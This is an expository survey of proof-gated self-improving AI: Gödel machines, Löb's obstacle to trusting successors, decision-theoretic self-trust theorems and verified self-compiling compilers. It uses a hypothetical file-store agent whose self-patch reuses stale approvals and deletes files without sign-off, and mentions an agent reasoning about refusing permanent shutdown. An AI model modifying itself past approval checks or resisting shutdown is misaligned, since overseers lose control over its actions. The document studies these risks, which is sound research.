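Infinitely many true improvements have no proof, so even an unlimited search for proofs would miss them. Moser and colleagues, who treat the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that requires proof, explain why using the score from their Theorem 1. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be an agent that obviously scores 1. Replacing an agent $p$ with $q$ is an improvement exactly when $p$ scores 0. But $p$ may score 0 because it runs forever, and nobody can confirm that by watching it.

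A sound gate of this kind must miss infinitely many of the agents that $q$ improves on, which are the agents that score 0. A computer can list everything that a proof system proves by going through all possible texts in order and keeping the valid proofs. If the gate missed nothing, this list would include every agent that scores 0. We could then find any agent's score by running it while checking the list, because it would either output something or appear there. Turing's result rules out such a method, so the list must have gaps. There must be infinitely many, because we could fill a finite number by hand and complete the list.

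In this example, the gate cannot prove that the old version of the agent fails. With a rule such as "never delete a file without approval", the problem is instead that the new version may always obey the rule even though no proof of this exists. Stronger axioms make some of these true statements provable but always leave infinitely many that are not. The Gödel machine may also revise its axioms, but the revision that Schmidhuber describes adds theorems that already follow from the old ones, which shortens later proofs but makes nothing new provable.

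Schmidhuber has two replies to worries of this kind. The first is that undecidability results such as Rice's theorem concern infinite domains, while a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events. This is a good reply for a machine that stops at a known time, where long proofs are likely to be a bigger obstacle than missing ones. The second is that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is much less convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove to be improvements.

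### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation. Their 2012 chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* deals mostly with what a program has to see and change to rewrite itself while it is running, which the original design had left fairly abstract. Besides its source code, the program needs the current values of its variables and its continuation, a representation of the computation still to come.

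Continuations allowed them to define utility one instruction at a time. Let $\bar s$ be the machine that is doing the evaluating, $s$ the hypothetical future state that it is considering, and $c$ the continuation. When the next instruction has only one possible result, leading to state $s'$ and continuation $c'$, the definition reduces to

$$u_{\bar s}(s,c)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[r_{\bar s}(s,\cdot)\big]+u_{\bar s}(s',c').$$

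The subscripts show which state of the machine supplies the beliefs and which supplies the reward function. The beliefs about the environment come from the future state $s$, because the machine will have learned more by then. The reward function $r$ comes from the present machine $\bar s$. If it also came from $s$, the machine could approve a rewrite just because it installed a reward function that gives higher rewards.

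Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also describe two ways to search. The machine can generate a candidate rewrite and try to settle the inequality for it in a sandboxed copy of its own state. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the required form. The two can be mixed, so there is a family of Gödel machines.

A program that inspects its own interpreter faces a regress, because another interpreter may be running that one, and so on. Steunebrink's programming system, Sleight, avoids this by using one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. He described it in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program in Sleight had about 50 million opportunities per second to stop and inspect itself. It could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

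Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but the proofs remained a problem. The team was still encoding the rules by which the system runs inside a program that the system itself was running, and saw Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how existing provers would handle running code that contained the prover, because automated reasoning normally assumes that its subject doesn't change during the reasoning.

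No full implementation has followed. A 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, lists the 2012 work among early attempts to close the gap between ideal models and practical systems, and calls the Gödel machine a "theoretical ceiling". Some later systems use the name but don't require proof. Statistical versions accept a change when the evidence for it is strong enough, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results.

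### Growing a system from experience

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also co-wrote a paper on a very different approach, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013). It describes a machine that starts from a small "seed" program and builds models of itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. The machine runs many processes in parallel and prioritizes those most valuable to its goals. Small changes build up as it works, justified by experience instead of proof. Its designers set limits on these changes.

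One objection to requiring proof is that a Gödel machine needs a description of what it will meet before it can prove anything about its future rewards. Nivel and colleagues designed their system for "underspecified circumstances", where the designers can't provide that description in advance. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber raised another objection in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). Researchers studying self-improvement usually start with an agent and a candidate modification and ask whether the agent can prove the modification safe and beneficial. This leaves out how the agent comes up with good candidates and how anyone builds an agent able to judge them.

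In the interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink doubted that anyone would succeed by programming a Gödel machine, starting it and waiting. He thought people would more likely have to raise an AI system like a child, spending a lot of time with it, giving it occasional school-like tests, and correcting it where necessary. On this view, supervision is part of the system's development, so the designers need not get everything right in the first version.

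Schmidhuber's older success-story algorithm uses experience instead of proof to decide which self-modifications to keep. It lets a learner modify itself freely, including the way it makes modifications. The algorithm periodically checks the learner's whole history and undoes any modifications that have not led to a higher rate of reward. Schmidhuber reports that such learners solved a complex task in a partly hidden environment. No Gödel machine has solved a comparable task. He still considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older algorithm only measures what earlier changes achieved and may keep changes that are far from optimal.

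The file-store agent illustrates the risk of accepting changes without proof. Its patch reused old plans together with their old approvals. The patch would have made the agent faster for weeks, and experience would have provided no reason to reject it until the wrong files were lost. Undoing the patch would restore the old planner but not the files. Experience is therefore a reasonable basis for accepting changes whose failures are frequent, visible and reversible, but a poor one when failures are rare and do permanent damage. Designers can set limits that prevent some of that damage, but only the kinds they thought of.

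Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that working on both approaches was a way of hedging bets. Later work brings back some of the reasoning that the experience-based approach left out. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outline Holon, a system designed so that the properties of the whole can be worked out from those of its parts. They argue that such a system must be able to reason about itself, because it needs to determine whether a desired property can be preserved.

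## Whether a reasoner can prove its successor trustworthy

A Gödel machine has to judge a successor by what the successor will do, but it cannot work out those actions in advance if the successor is more capable. A program that could predict every move of a better chess player could play those moves itself. According to the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent must therefore be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. It must rely on something general, such as a proof that every action the successor takes will have passed a certain check.

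The same problem arises within one mind. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know beforehand what it will think, but would stop deliberating if it expected those thoughts to be directed at losing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, started most of the formal work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares treat an agent's reasoning about its future versions as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests. Researchers in this area say a property "tiles" if no version of the agent is motivated to change it, so it repeats from version to version like a pattern of tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust similarly in *Understanding Trust*. One version trusts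 its successor if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that successor.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let $T$ be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. One would expect $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for every $\varphi$, since it amounts to saying that $T$'s proofs are reliable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this almost never happens:

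$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ outright.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $L$, equivalent to $\Box L\to\varphi$. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, because checking a finite proof is a mechanical calculation. Together, $L$ and $\Box L$ imply $\varphi$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$ too. $T$ can carry out this argument itself, so it proves $\Box L\to\Box\varphi$. Suppose $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. Then it proves $\Box L\to\varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, hence $\Box L$ and $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

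Suppose the file-store agent takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe, meaning that it deletes nothing without approval. The agent is considering a successor with a better planner and the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove for every action $b$ that

$$\text{the successor does } b\ \to\ \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

To approve the successor, the agent needs the same statement without the box. The missing step is $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)\to\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, and by Löb's theorem $T$ proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one at a time, which is the work it wanted to delegate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. It arises even if the successor has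 no faults and the agent knows that they both reason from the same axioms.

The obstacle affects even an assistant that takes no actions. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved $A$, the machine learns only that $A$ is provable. To accept $A$, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to write out, the machine can know that it exists and still be unable to act on it.

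### Weaker theories and numbers that nobody specifies

A stronger theory can prove a weaker one reliable. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with added axioms stating that whatever $T$ proves is true, let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_{99}$, but the hundredth successor reasons in $T$ and cannot approve a successor of its own. Extending the sequence beyond all the finite levels doesn't help, because any descent still ends after finitely many steps.

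The later agents also lose some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. The general result becomes provable if we add the assumption that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. An agent that drops this assumption can therefore no longer prove that the player wins against every hydra.

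Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever. One uses an infinite list of theories, all containing $T$, in which each theory has axioms stating that the next one's theorems are true. Without a further restriction, these theories are contradictory. The first theory could prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in the second theory if every index goes up by one. It would then prove that its own theorems are true, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. To prevent this, theory number $n$ can use its axiom only if $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. A finite calculation confirms this for any given $n$, but $T$ cannot prove it for all $n$, so the index-raising argument fails. The drawback is that the theories in the list prove that ZF is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician thinks is false.

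The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory with an extra symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number. If $\kappa$ is positive and the theory proves a statement, the agent may conclude that statement with $\kappa-1$ in place of $\kappa$. When the successor proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, its predecessor can therefore conclude that the action is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. The theory is consistent with every value of $\kappa$, so people outside the system can assume $\kappa$ is as large as they like. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, lowering $\kappa$ at each step does not end the chain of successors, because the agent never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can always build another. The reply is mathematically correct, but it is hard to say what $\kappa$ would mean to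 a company with files to protect. Weaver calls the two constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

### Acting on the existence of a proof

A simpler repair would let the agent act on a proof that a safety proof exists. This solves the problem of the theorem-proving assistant, but Weaver shows that it leaves gaps. Suppose the agent proves "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable". Proving either half would be enough to permit the action, but the agent has proved neither. It may also prove that every individual request has a safety proof and still be unable to prove that all requests are safe.

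Making the rule recursive does not close these gaps. If the rule counts an action as acceptable when it is safe or when $T$ proves it acceptable, then $T$ can prove, for every action $x$, the statement "if $T$ proves that $x$ is acceptable, then $x$ is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, $T$ therefore proves every action acceptable, including one that erases the whole file store.

Weaver's own solution adds a new term to the theory, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The agent may infer from $A$ that $A$ is assertible, but the logic has no general rule for inferring $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". The extended theory can then prove that all its theorems are assertible while avoiding the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Under a licensing rule, whenever $A$ permits an action, "$A$ is assertible" also permits it. The axioms also let the agent combine cases, so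 if it proves that each request is assertibly safe, it can infer that "all requests are safe" is assertible.

The agent has to give up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, for statements about assertibility. It also depends more heavily on its axioms. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false but consistent axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended theory proves "0 = 1" assertible. Every other statement then becomes assertible too, so the agent may take any action.

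Assertibility works well for a successor that only proves theorems. If the successor also acts, the first agent has to approve all its future judgements at once. Weaver can manage this only with an endless decreasing sequence of numbers, which have to be nonstandard because ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever. Weaver thinks a standard solution is unlikely unless the problem changes. One way to change it is to forbid the successor to act. In the file store, a new planner could look for proofs that a plan is safe while the old, unmodified code carried out the deletions.

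In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) returns to the idea of proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The file-store agent could already prove this about its successor. It never has to show that whatever $T$ proves safe is actually safe, because the people who rely on the agent assume this when they decide to trust $T$, which they would have to do in any case. Payor describes the idea as old and the construction as brittle. For instance, a successor that adopted stronger axioms might act on proofs that were no longer proofs in $T$.

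*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working program that can change even the policies governing its own modification. The program is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, and code at one level can modify the interpreter above it. A gate checks each change against a policy, and code can change that policy only through the gate one level up. Each change needs a proof, checked by Lean, that it adds new behaviour without altering any existing result. For example, the gate accepts a change that lets a number be applied to others as if it were a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. No level has to prove its own reasoning sound, because every level relies on Lean's small proof-checking kernel, which stays fixed. Amin lists the theory of repeated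 reflection, in which a system repeatedly reasons about its own reasoning, among the open questions.

### Agents that do not know what they believe

Löb's proof requires that $T$ can verify its own proofs. The counterpart in logics of belief is positive introspection, the axiom that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most common logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this axiom, and that they become contradictory once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Ahrenbach's alternative logic replaces the axiom with a weaker requirement, that an agent believes something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. In this logic an agent can believe "if I believe $p$, then $p$ is true" without believing $p$, which Löb's theorem would rule out.

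An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of $T$ cannot use this escape, because $T$ can confirm its own finite proofs. For other agents, a contradiction remains even after the repair. Let $D$ be the sentence "the agent does not know $D$". Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, so if the agent knew $D$, then $D$ would be true and the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know $D$, which is what $D$ states, so the logic has proved $D$. By another of the logic's rules, the agent knows everything the logic proves, so it does know $D$, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use positive introspection. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963.

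Restricting the logic to belief avoids that contradiction. But if the agent also believes, for each statement, that the statement is true if the agent believes it, a similar sentence about belief leads to contradictory beliefs. Such an agent can trust some of its beliefs individually, but it must trust all of them to approve a successor that thinks the same way.

### From proofs to probabilities

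In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The theorem depends on exact self-knowledge, and an agent that works with probabilities can be slightly unsure of its own probabilities.

An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign one to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 50%". If it assigns 30%, it knows the sentence is true and should have assigned 100%, and if it assigns 70%, it knows the sentence is false and should have assigned 0%. The agent can avoid this contradiction by assigning exactly 50% while being unable to tell whether its probability is 50% or slightly less. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework along these lines, in which an agent knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but never perfectly.

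Armstrong had removed a proof that self-trust was impossible without showing that it was possible. Demski and colleagues set out to show that it was, and they describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent refuses once the coin lands heads, because paying would then only lose it $10, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent doesn't need the rewrite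 because it would already pay.

Demski and colleagues treat an agent's policy $\pi$ as a table that lists an action for every observation. A self-modifying action overwrites other entries in the table. For any policy $\pi$ there is an effective policy $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$ that looks the same from outside but contains no self-modification: the agent pretends to edit itself and later does what the edit would have made it do. The assumption of policy fairness is that only this outward behaviour affects the expected utility $u$:

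$$\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi_1]=\mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi_2].$$

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole input-output table in one calculation. Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because choosing the effective policy directly does equally well.

The file-store agent satisfies policy fairness if the company cares only about which files survive and which requests get answers, but not if the company also penalizes the agent for computing time. The patch that stores old plans was meant to save the agent from repeating work, so pretending to install it would not bring the same benefit. Policy fairness therefore excludes one of the most common reasons for modifying software, which is to do the same thing using less computing time.

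Theorem 1 also fails to satisfy the Vingean principle, because an agent that fills in the whole table at the start has no later decisions to trust. UDT 1.0, the earlier version, chooses each action when the situation comes up, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and presses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green $2, so it may press red both times and miss the $10. Such an agent would choose to install a patch that forced it to press green.

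Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming policy coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, judged singly, must look at least as good as the agent's own action. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single press of green looks worse than red. Under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action (Theorem 2). But this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Demski and colleagues write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

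### An agent that reasons about its own later choice

In Theorem 3 the agent has to reason about how it will decide. Suppose that on Monday the file-store agent can install a patch that fixes what it will do if the disk is full on Friday. Without the patch, it will decide on Friday. The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. *Limited self-modification.* The patch fixes the response to one other situation and cannot install further patches. A new planner that handled thousands of different requests would not qualify.
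2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Installing the patch is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it and then doing on Friday what it would have required.
3. *Faith in joint argmax.* The agent expects the result of choosing the best combination of actions to be worth at least as much as the best combination it can name now. An agent that suspects errors in its own calculations does not meet this condition.
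4. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the best choice for Friday, judged separately, is also the best one when judged together with Monday's choice. The button game violates this.
5. *Knowledge of decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule on Friday. It could not be if somebody else might edit its code on Wednesday.

Write $V$ for expected utility, $m$ for installing the patch, $\hat m$ for pretending to, and $b$ for what the patch would make the agent do on Friday. Let $a$ range over Monday's actions that modify nothing, and $a'$ over Friday's actions. The proof is then a short chain:

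$$V(m)=V(\hat m,b)\le\max_{a,a'}V(a,a')\le\max_a V(a,\text{Friday's own choice})=\max_a V(a).$$

The first equality follows from fine-grained fairness. The first inequality holds because no pair of actions is better than the best pair. The second inequality follows from two conditions, faith in joint argmax and action coordination, and the last equality follows from knowledge of the decision procedure. Installing the patch is therefore never better than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. An appendix proves a variant in which knowing one choice never changes which other choice is best.

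The agent in Theorem 3 does not know what it will do on Friday, so the result barely satisfies the Vingean principle. Demski and colleagues compare trust in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They expect future work can relax the limit on self-modification, but not remove it for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

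All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may choose either of two options with equal utility, so the theorems do not guarantee that it will keep an approval step that its utility function gives no value.

The theorems also use expected values as if the agent had already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world. The best-developed alternative to logical omniscience is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit those probabilities indefinitely.

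Demski and colleagues want to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory (UDT) but have not yet managed to. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has not had time to compute much. The agent ought to use what it has worked out since then, unless it has a good reason not to.

In one version of Omega's game, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should use them, and pay only if it estimates the chance of heads at less than 10/11. If Omega averages over every set of flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet found a rule that tells an agent when to use the results of its own thinking and when to ignore them. Another problem is that a full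 description of the agent's beliefs is longer than any sentence those beliefs cover. Demski and colleagues describe a partial fix by Sam Eisenstat and conjecture that, with further conditions, it would give a tiling theorem, though they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

### Whether the obstacle matters for trained networks

Current AI systems do not act on proofs. A language model that edits its own scaffold needs a test suite or a reviewer to accept the patch, which does not require a proof that $T$'s theorems are true. People also change how they think, and trust their later judgement, without having solved Löb's problem. Critics made both points when the 2013 draft appeared, and asked why anyone should expect the obstacle to come up in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the paper was meant to turn a vague worry about stable self-modification into a problem precise enough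 to work on, and did not predict that the obstacle would block AI.

The better argument for this research is that self-trust needs a justification whatever form the reasoning takes. An agent offered $10 to shut itself down permanently has a good reason to refuse only if it expects its future decisions to be worth more than $10, so it needs some grounds for relying on reasoning it has not done yet. Using test results and probabilities changes the form of those grounds, but the agent still needs them. In *seeking collaborators*, a description of the tiling research project, Demski treats self-modification as one case of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. Demski and colleagues apply that question to people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and to an AI that should not interfere when people correct it.

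This is a good reason to study the problem, but it is not evidence that trained systems will fail because of it. Even in a system that uses proofs, the Löbian obstacle arises only if the system itself must approve its successor's reasoning. If people make that decision, they can rely on $T$ without proving it sound, as mathematicians routinely do. The obstacle becomes more relevant as AI systems write more proofs, since a company could soon let its agent install any patch that comes with a proof. The obstacle would arise only for patches that replace the proof checker and its axioms. Most patches would not do this, and the company could have its engineers decide whether to install those that do.

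The probabilistic theorems are further from practice. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice. Their third theorem requires an agent to be certain of the rule it will use to make later decisions, and nobody can yet write down such a rule for a large neural network.

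## Programs that rewrite code under a proved guarantee

Some compilers already rebuild themselves under a proved guarantee. A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Engineers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself, and they use each version to build the next. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds compilers with proofs of correctness, argued in 2026 that this makes compilers a good place to study safe recursive self-improvement. The work has commercial value because better-compiled code lets AI companies run the same models on less hardware. Compilers also have an unusually clear requirement, which is that the machine code must behave as the source code does.

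### A compiler that compiles itself

Write $B(p)$ for the input-output behaviour of a program $p$, and $c(p)$ for the machine code that a compiler $c$ produces from $p$. The compiler is correct if

$$B(c(p))=B(p)\quad\text{for every source program } p.$$

A compiler is a program with inputs and outputs, so this also holds when $p$ is a compiler. Let $s$ be the source code of a compiler that somebody has proved correct. Let $c_0$ be any correct compiler, and let each version compile $s$ to produce the next, so that $c_{n+1}=c_n(s)$. If $c_n$ is correct, then $B(c_{n+1})=B(s)$. Whether a compiler is correct depends only on its behaviour, so $c_{n+1}$ is correct too. By induction, every later version is correct.

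People do the hard part of this proof once, before the first version runs. No version has to verify its successor's reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, the loop stops improving it after $c_2$. Both $c_1$ and $c_2$ behave as $s$ does, so they produce the same machine code from $s$, and every later version is identical to $c_2$. For further gains, engineers can write a better compiler $s'$, but then somebody has to prove $s'$ correct. Alternatively, the compiler can search for faster code until its time runs out, in which case a faster version gets further through the search. The induction still works, because it requires only that every possible output behaves like the source. Chlipala proposes, as a challenge problem, a verified compiler of this second kind that compiles itself and searches a large space of alternative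 programs in parallel. Existing verified compilers search much less.

A compiler that reproduces itself exactly can still be wrong, because it can make the same translation mistake every time. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that an AI agent wrote from scratch, along with the assembler, compiler and linker that build it. These tools compile themselves to byte-identical copies, but nobody proved them correct, and they accounted for 91 of the project's 113 product defects. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, warned in 1984 that a compromised compiler could pass a hidden flaw on to later versions of itself while its source code showed no sign of it.

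The best-known verified compiler, CompCert, cannot compile itself, because it translates C and its authors wrote it in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, reported what they believe was the first verified compiler to do so. CakeML is a dialect of the programming language ML, and the work took place inside HOL4, another proof assistant. It went as follows:

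1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved it correct.
2. A tool translated this function into CakeML source code and produced a proof that the source code implements the function.
3. They evaluated the function on that source code inside HOL4. The result was a theorem stating exactly which low-level code the compiler produces from its own source.
4. By the correctness theorem from the first step, that low-level code implements the compiler. A further verified translation turned it into machine code for ordinary PC processors.

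The induction needs a correct $c_0$ to start from. The team uses the function inside HOL4 as $c_0$, so they trust HOL4 instead of an ordinary compiler. Nobody had proved an ordinary compiler correct for this language, so relying on one would have weakened the guarantee.

The final theorem allows three outcomes when the CakeML system runs a program. It may finish with an output that the language definition permits, run forever after printing such an output, or stop with an out-of-memory error. A useless system that always stopped immediately with that error would also satisfy the theorem. People know from running CakeML that it is not like that, and the CakeML project distributes binaries that it built in this way.

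### Code that does not exist until the program runs

CakeML compiles itself between runs. Proving things about a program that writes new code while it is running is harder, because methods for reasoning about programs usually take the code as fixed. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007) addressed this early on in *Certified self-modifying code*. Ebner (2026) credits them in *SafeJIT* with a framework for reasoning locally about code that a program generates and stores in writable memory. This approach treats instructions as ordinary memory contents, so a proof has to establish what is at an address before the program jumps there.

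The main practical use is the just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which web browsers use to speed up the programs on a page. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, verified a small one against a realistic model of self-modifying machine code. The model includes the instruction cache, which holds copies of recent instructions that the processor may keep running after the program has overwritten the originals. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023), in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, let CakeML programs compile and run new code. The new code goes into memory directly after the old code, and the two can call each other. Their invariant is that after each addition the whole program is valid, as if the compiler had produced it all at once.

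SafeJIT, from November 2026, extends such proofs to a more aggressive kind of compiler. It is a small engine for JavaScript, the language of web pages, that first runs each function slowly and records the types of the values involved. If an addition has only ever involved small integers, the engine generates fast integer code, preceded by a guard that checks the values. If the check fails, the engine goes back to the slow method. A compiler that wrongly removes a guard can make the program treat a number as a memory address, and attackers have used errors of this kind to break into browsers.

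The machine code did not exist when Ebner's AI agents finished the proof, and an attacker may choose the program it is compiled from, so the theorem has to cover every JavaScript program and every possible record of types. The proof has two layers. The first shows that a mathematical model of the compiler produces safe code for every valid function and every record. The second shows that the compiler in the executable writes exactly the code that the model would.

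Some parts of such a system need no proof. SafeJIT contains an analysis that guesses the types of variables in a loop, and Ebner left it unverified. The generated code checks the guesses on entering the loop, so a wrong guess can slow the program but cannot make it unsafe. Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023), in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, also leave the choice of what to optimise unverified. Their correctness proof holds for any choice, though it assumes that a few hand-written routines and the assembler work as specified. This design would suit other self-modifying systems, because the part that proposes changes can be as complicated as needed, and could even be a neural network.

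In all of these systems, the generated code changes but the generator stays the same. SafeJIT may write new machine code, but it cannot change its method of generating code. If Ebner's agents redesign the compiler, they have to redo part of the proof. The file-store agent's patch to its own planning module is a redesign in this sense.

### What a correct program is still free to do

A specification usually allows more than one acceptable result. Chlipala's example is an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order. The server could use one order when the boss's inbox contains a certain message and another when it doesn't. Every list would be correct, but the employee could tell from the order whether the boss had that message. A compiler has even more freedom, because many different machine-code programs can correctly implement the same source code. A server that compiles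 code for several customers could use harmless-looking choices in one customer's program to reveal another's code.

A server required to give the same list in both cases can still leak information by taking longer in one of them. Even if the total time is the same, another program on the same machine may be able to detect when the server writes to memory. Engineers call such indirect leaks side channels. A proof about outputs alone does not rule them out, and Ebner's theorem does not cover them either.

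Chlipala's remedy is a menu of allowed behaviours. Let $x$ be the public part of the situation, $h$ the secret part, $R(x)$ the set of acceptable answers, and $g(x,h)$ the answer that the system gives. The ordinary specification requires

$$g(x,h)\in R(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } h,$$

which lets the system choose afresh each time and consult $h$ when it does. For the menu, designers write down a set $M$ of functions of $x$ alone, all of which give acceptable answers, and require that

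$$\text{there is an } f\in M \text{ such that } g(x,h)=f(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } h.$$

The system now makes one choice, and after that $h$ does not influence its answers. If $f(x)$ also describes the timing, the rule closes the timing channel too. Chlipala and colleagues have used a similar rule to prove that a compiler introduces no timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must choose one deterministic behaviour that depends only on non-secret information.

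The menu lets the system find optimisations that nobody thought of, which a single prescribed behaviour would not. But a system that modifies itself may choose from the menu again with every new version. If the menu has eight entries and the choice may depend on secrets, each choice can reveal up to three bits, so a thousand versions can reveal up to 3,000 bits. The invariant must therefore also restrict what each new choice may depend on.

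Someone also has to write the menu, which is feasible for a compiler because engineers can state precisely which data are secret and what counts as the same behaviour. Chlipala also imagines a menu of ways to design factories that all respect human rights, but no one knows how to write that condition in a form that a proof assistant accepts, and the menu doesn't make this easier.

### From person-years to weeks

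Until recently, the work of writing proofs kept most of these methods out of ordinary engineering. The standard example is seL4, the first general-purpose operating system kernel (the central program that controls access to memory, files and devices) with a full proof of correctness. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the 2009 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Ebner adds that about 11 of those person-years went into the seL4 proof and the rest into frameworks and tools.

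In October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* described a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, runs on several processors at once, and keeps files on a disk that may lose power at any moment. AI agents, mostly versions of Claude, wrote the proofs. The effort took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines for Rocq to check, about 240 for each line of the kernel. Tools generated about a fifth of those lines. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several cloud machines was an additional cost.

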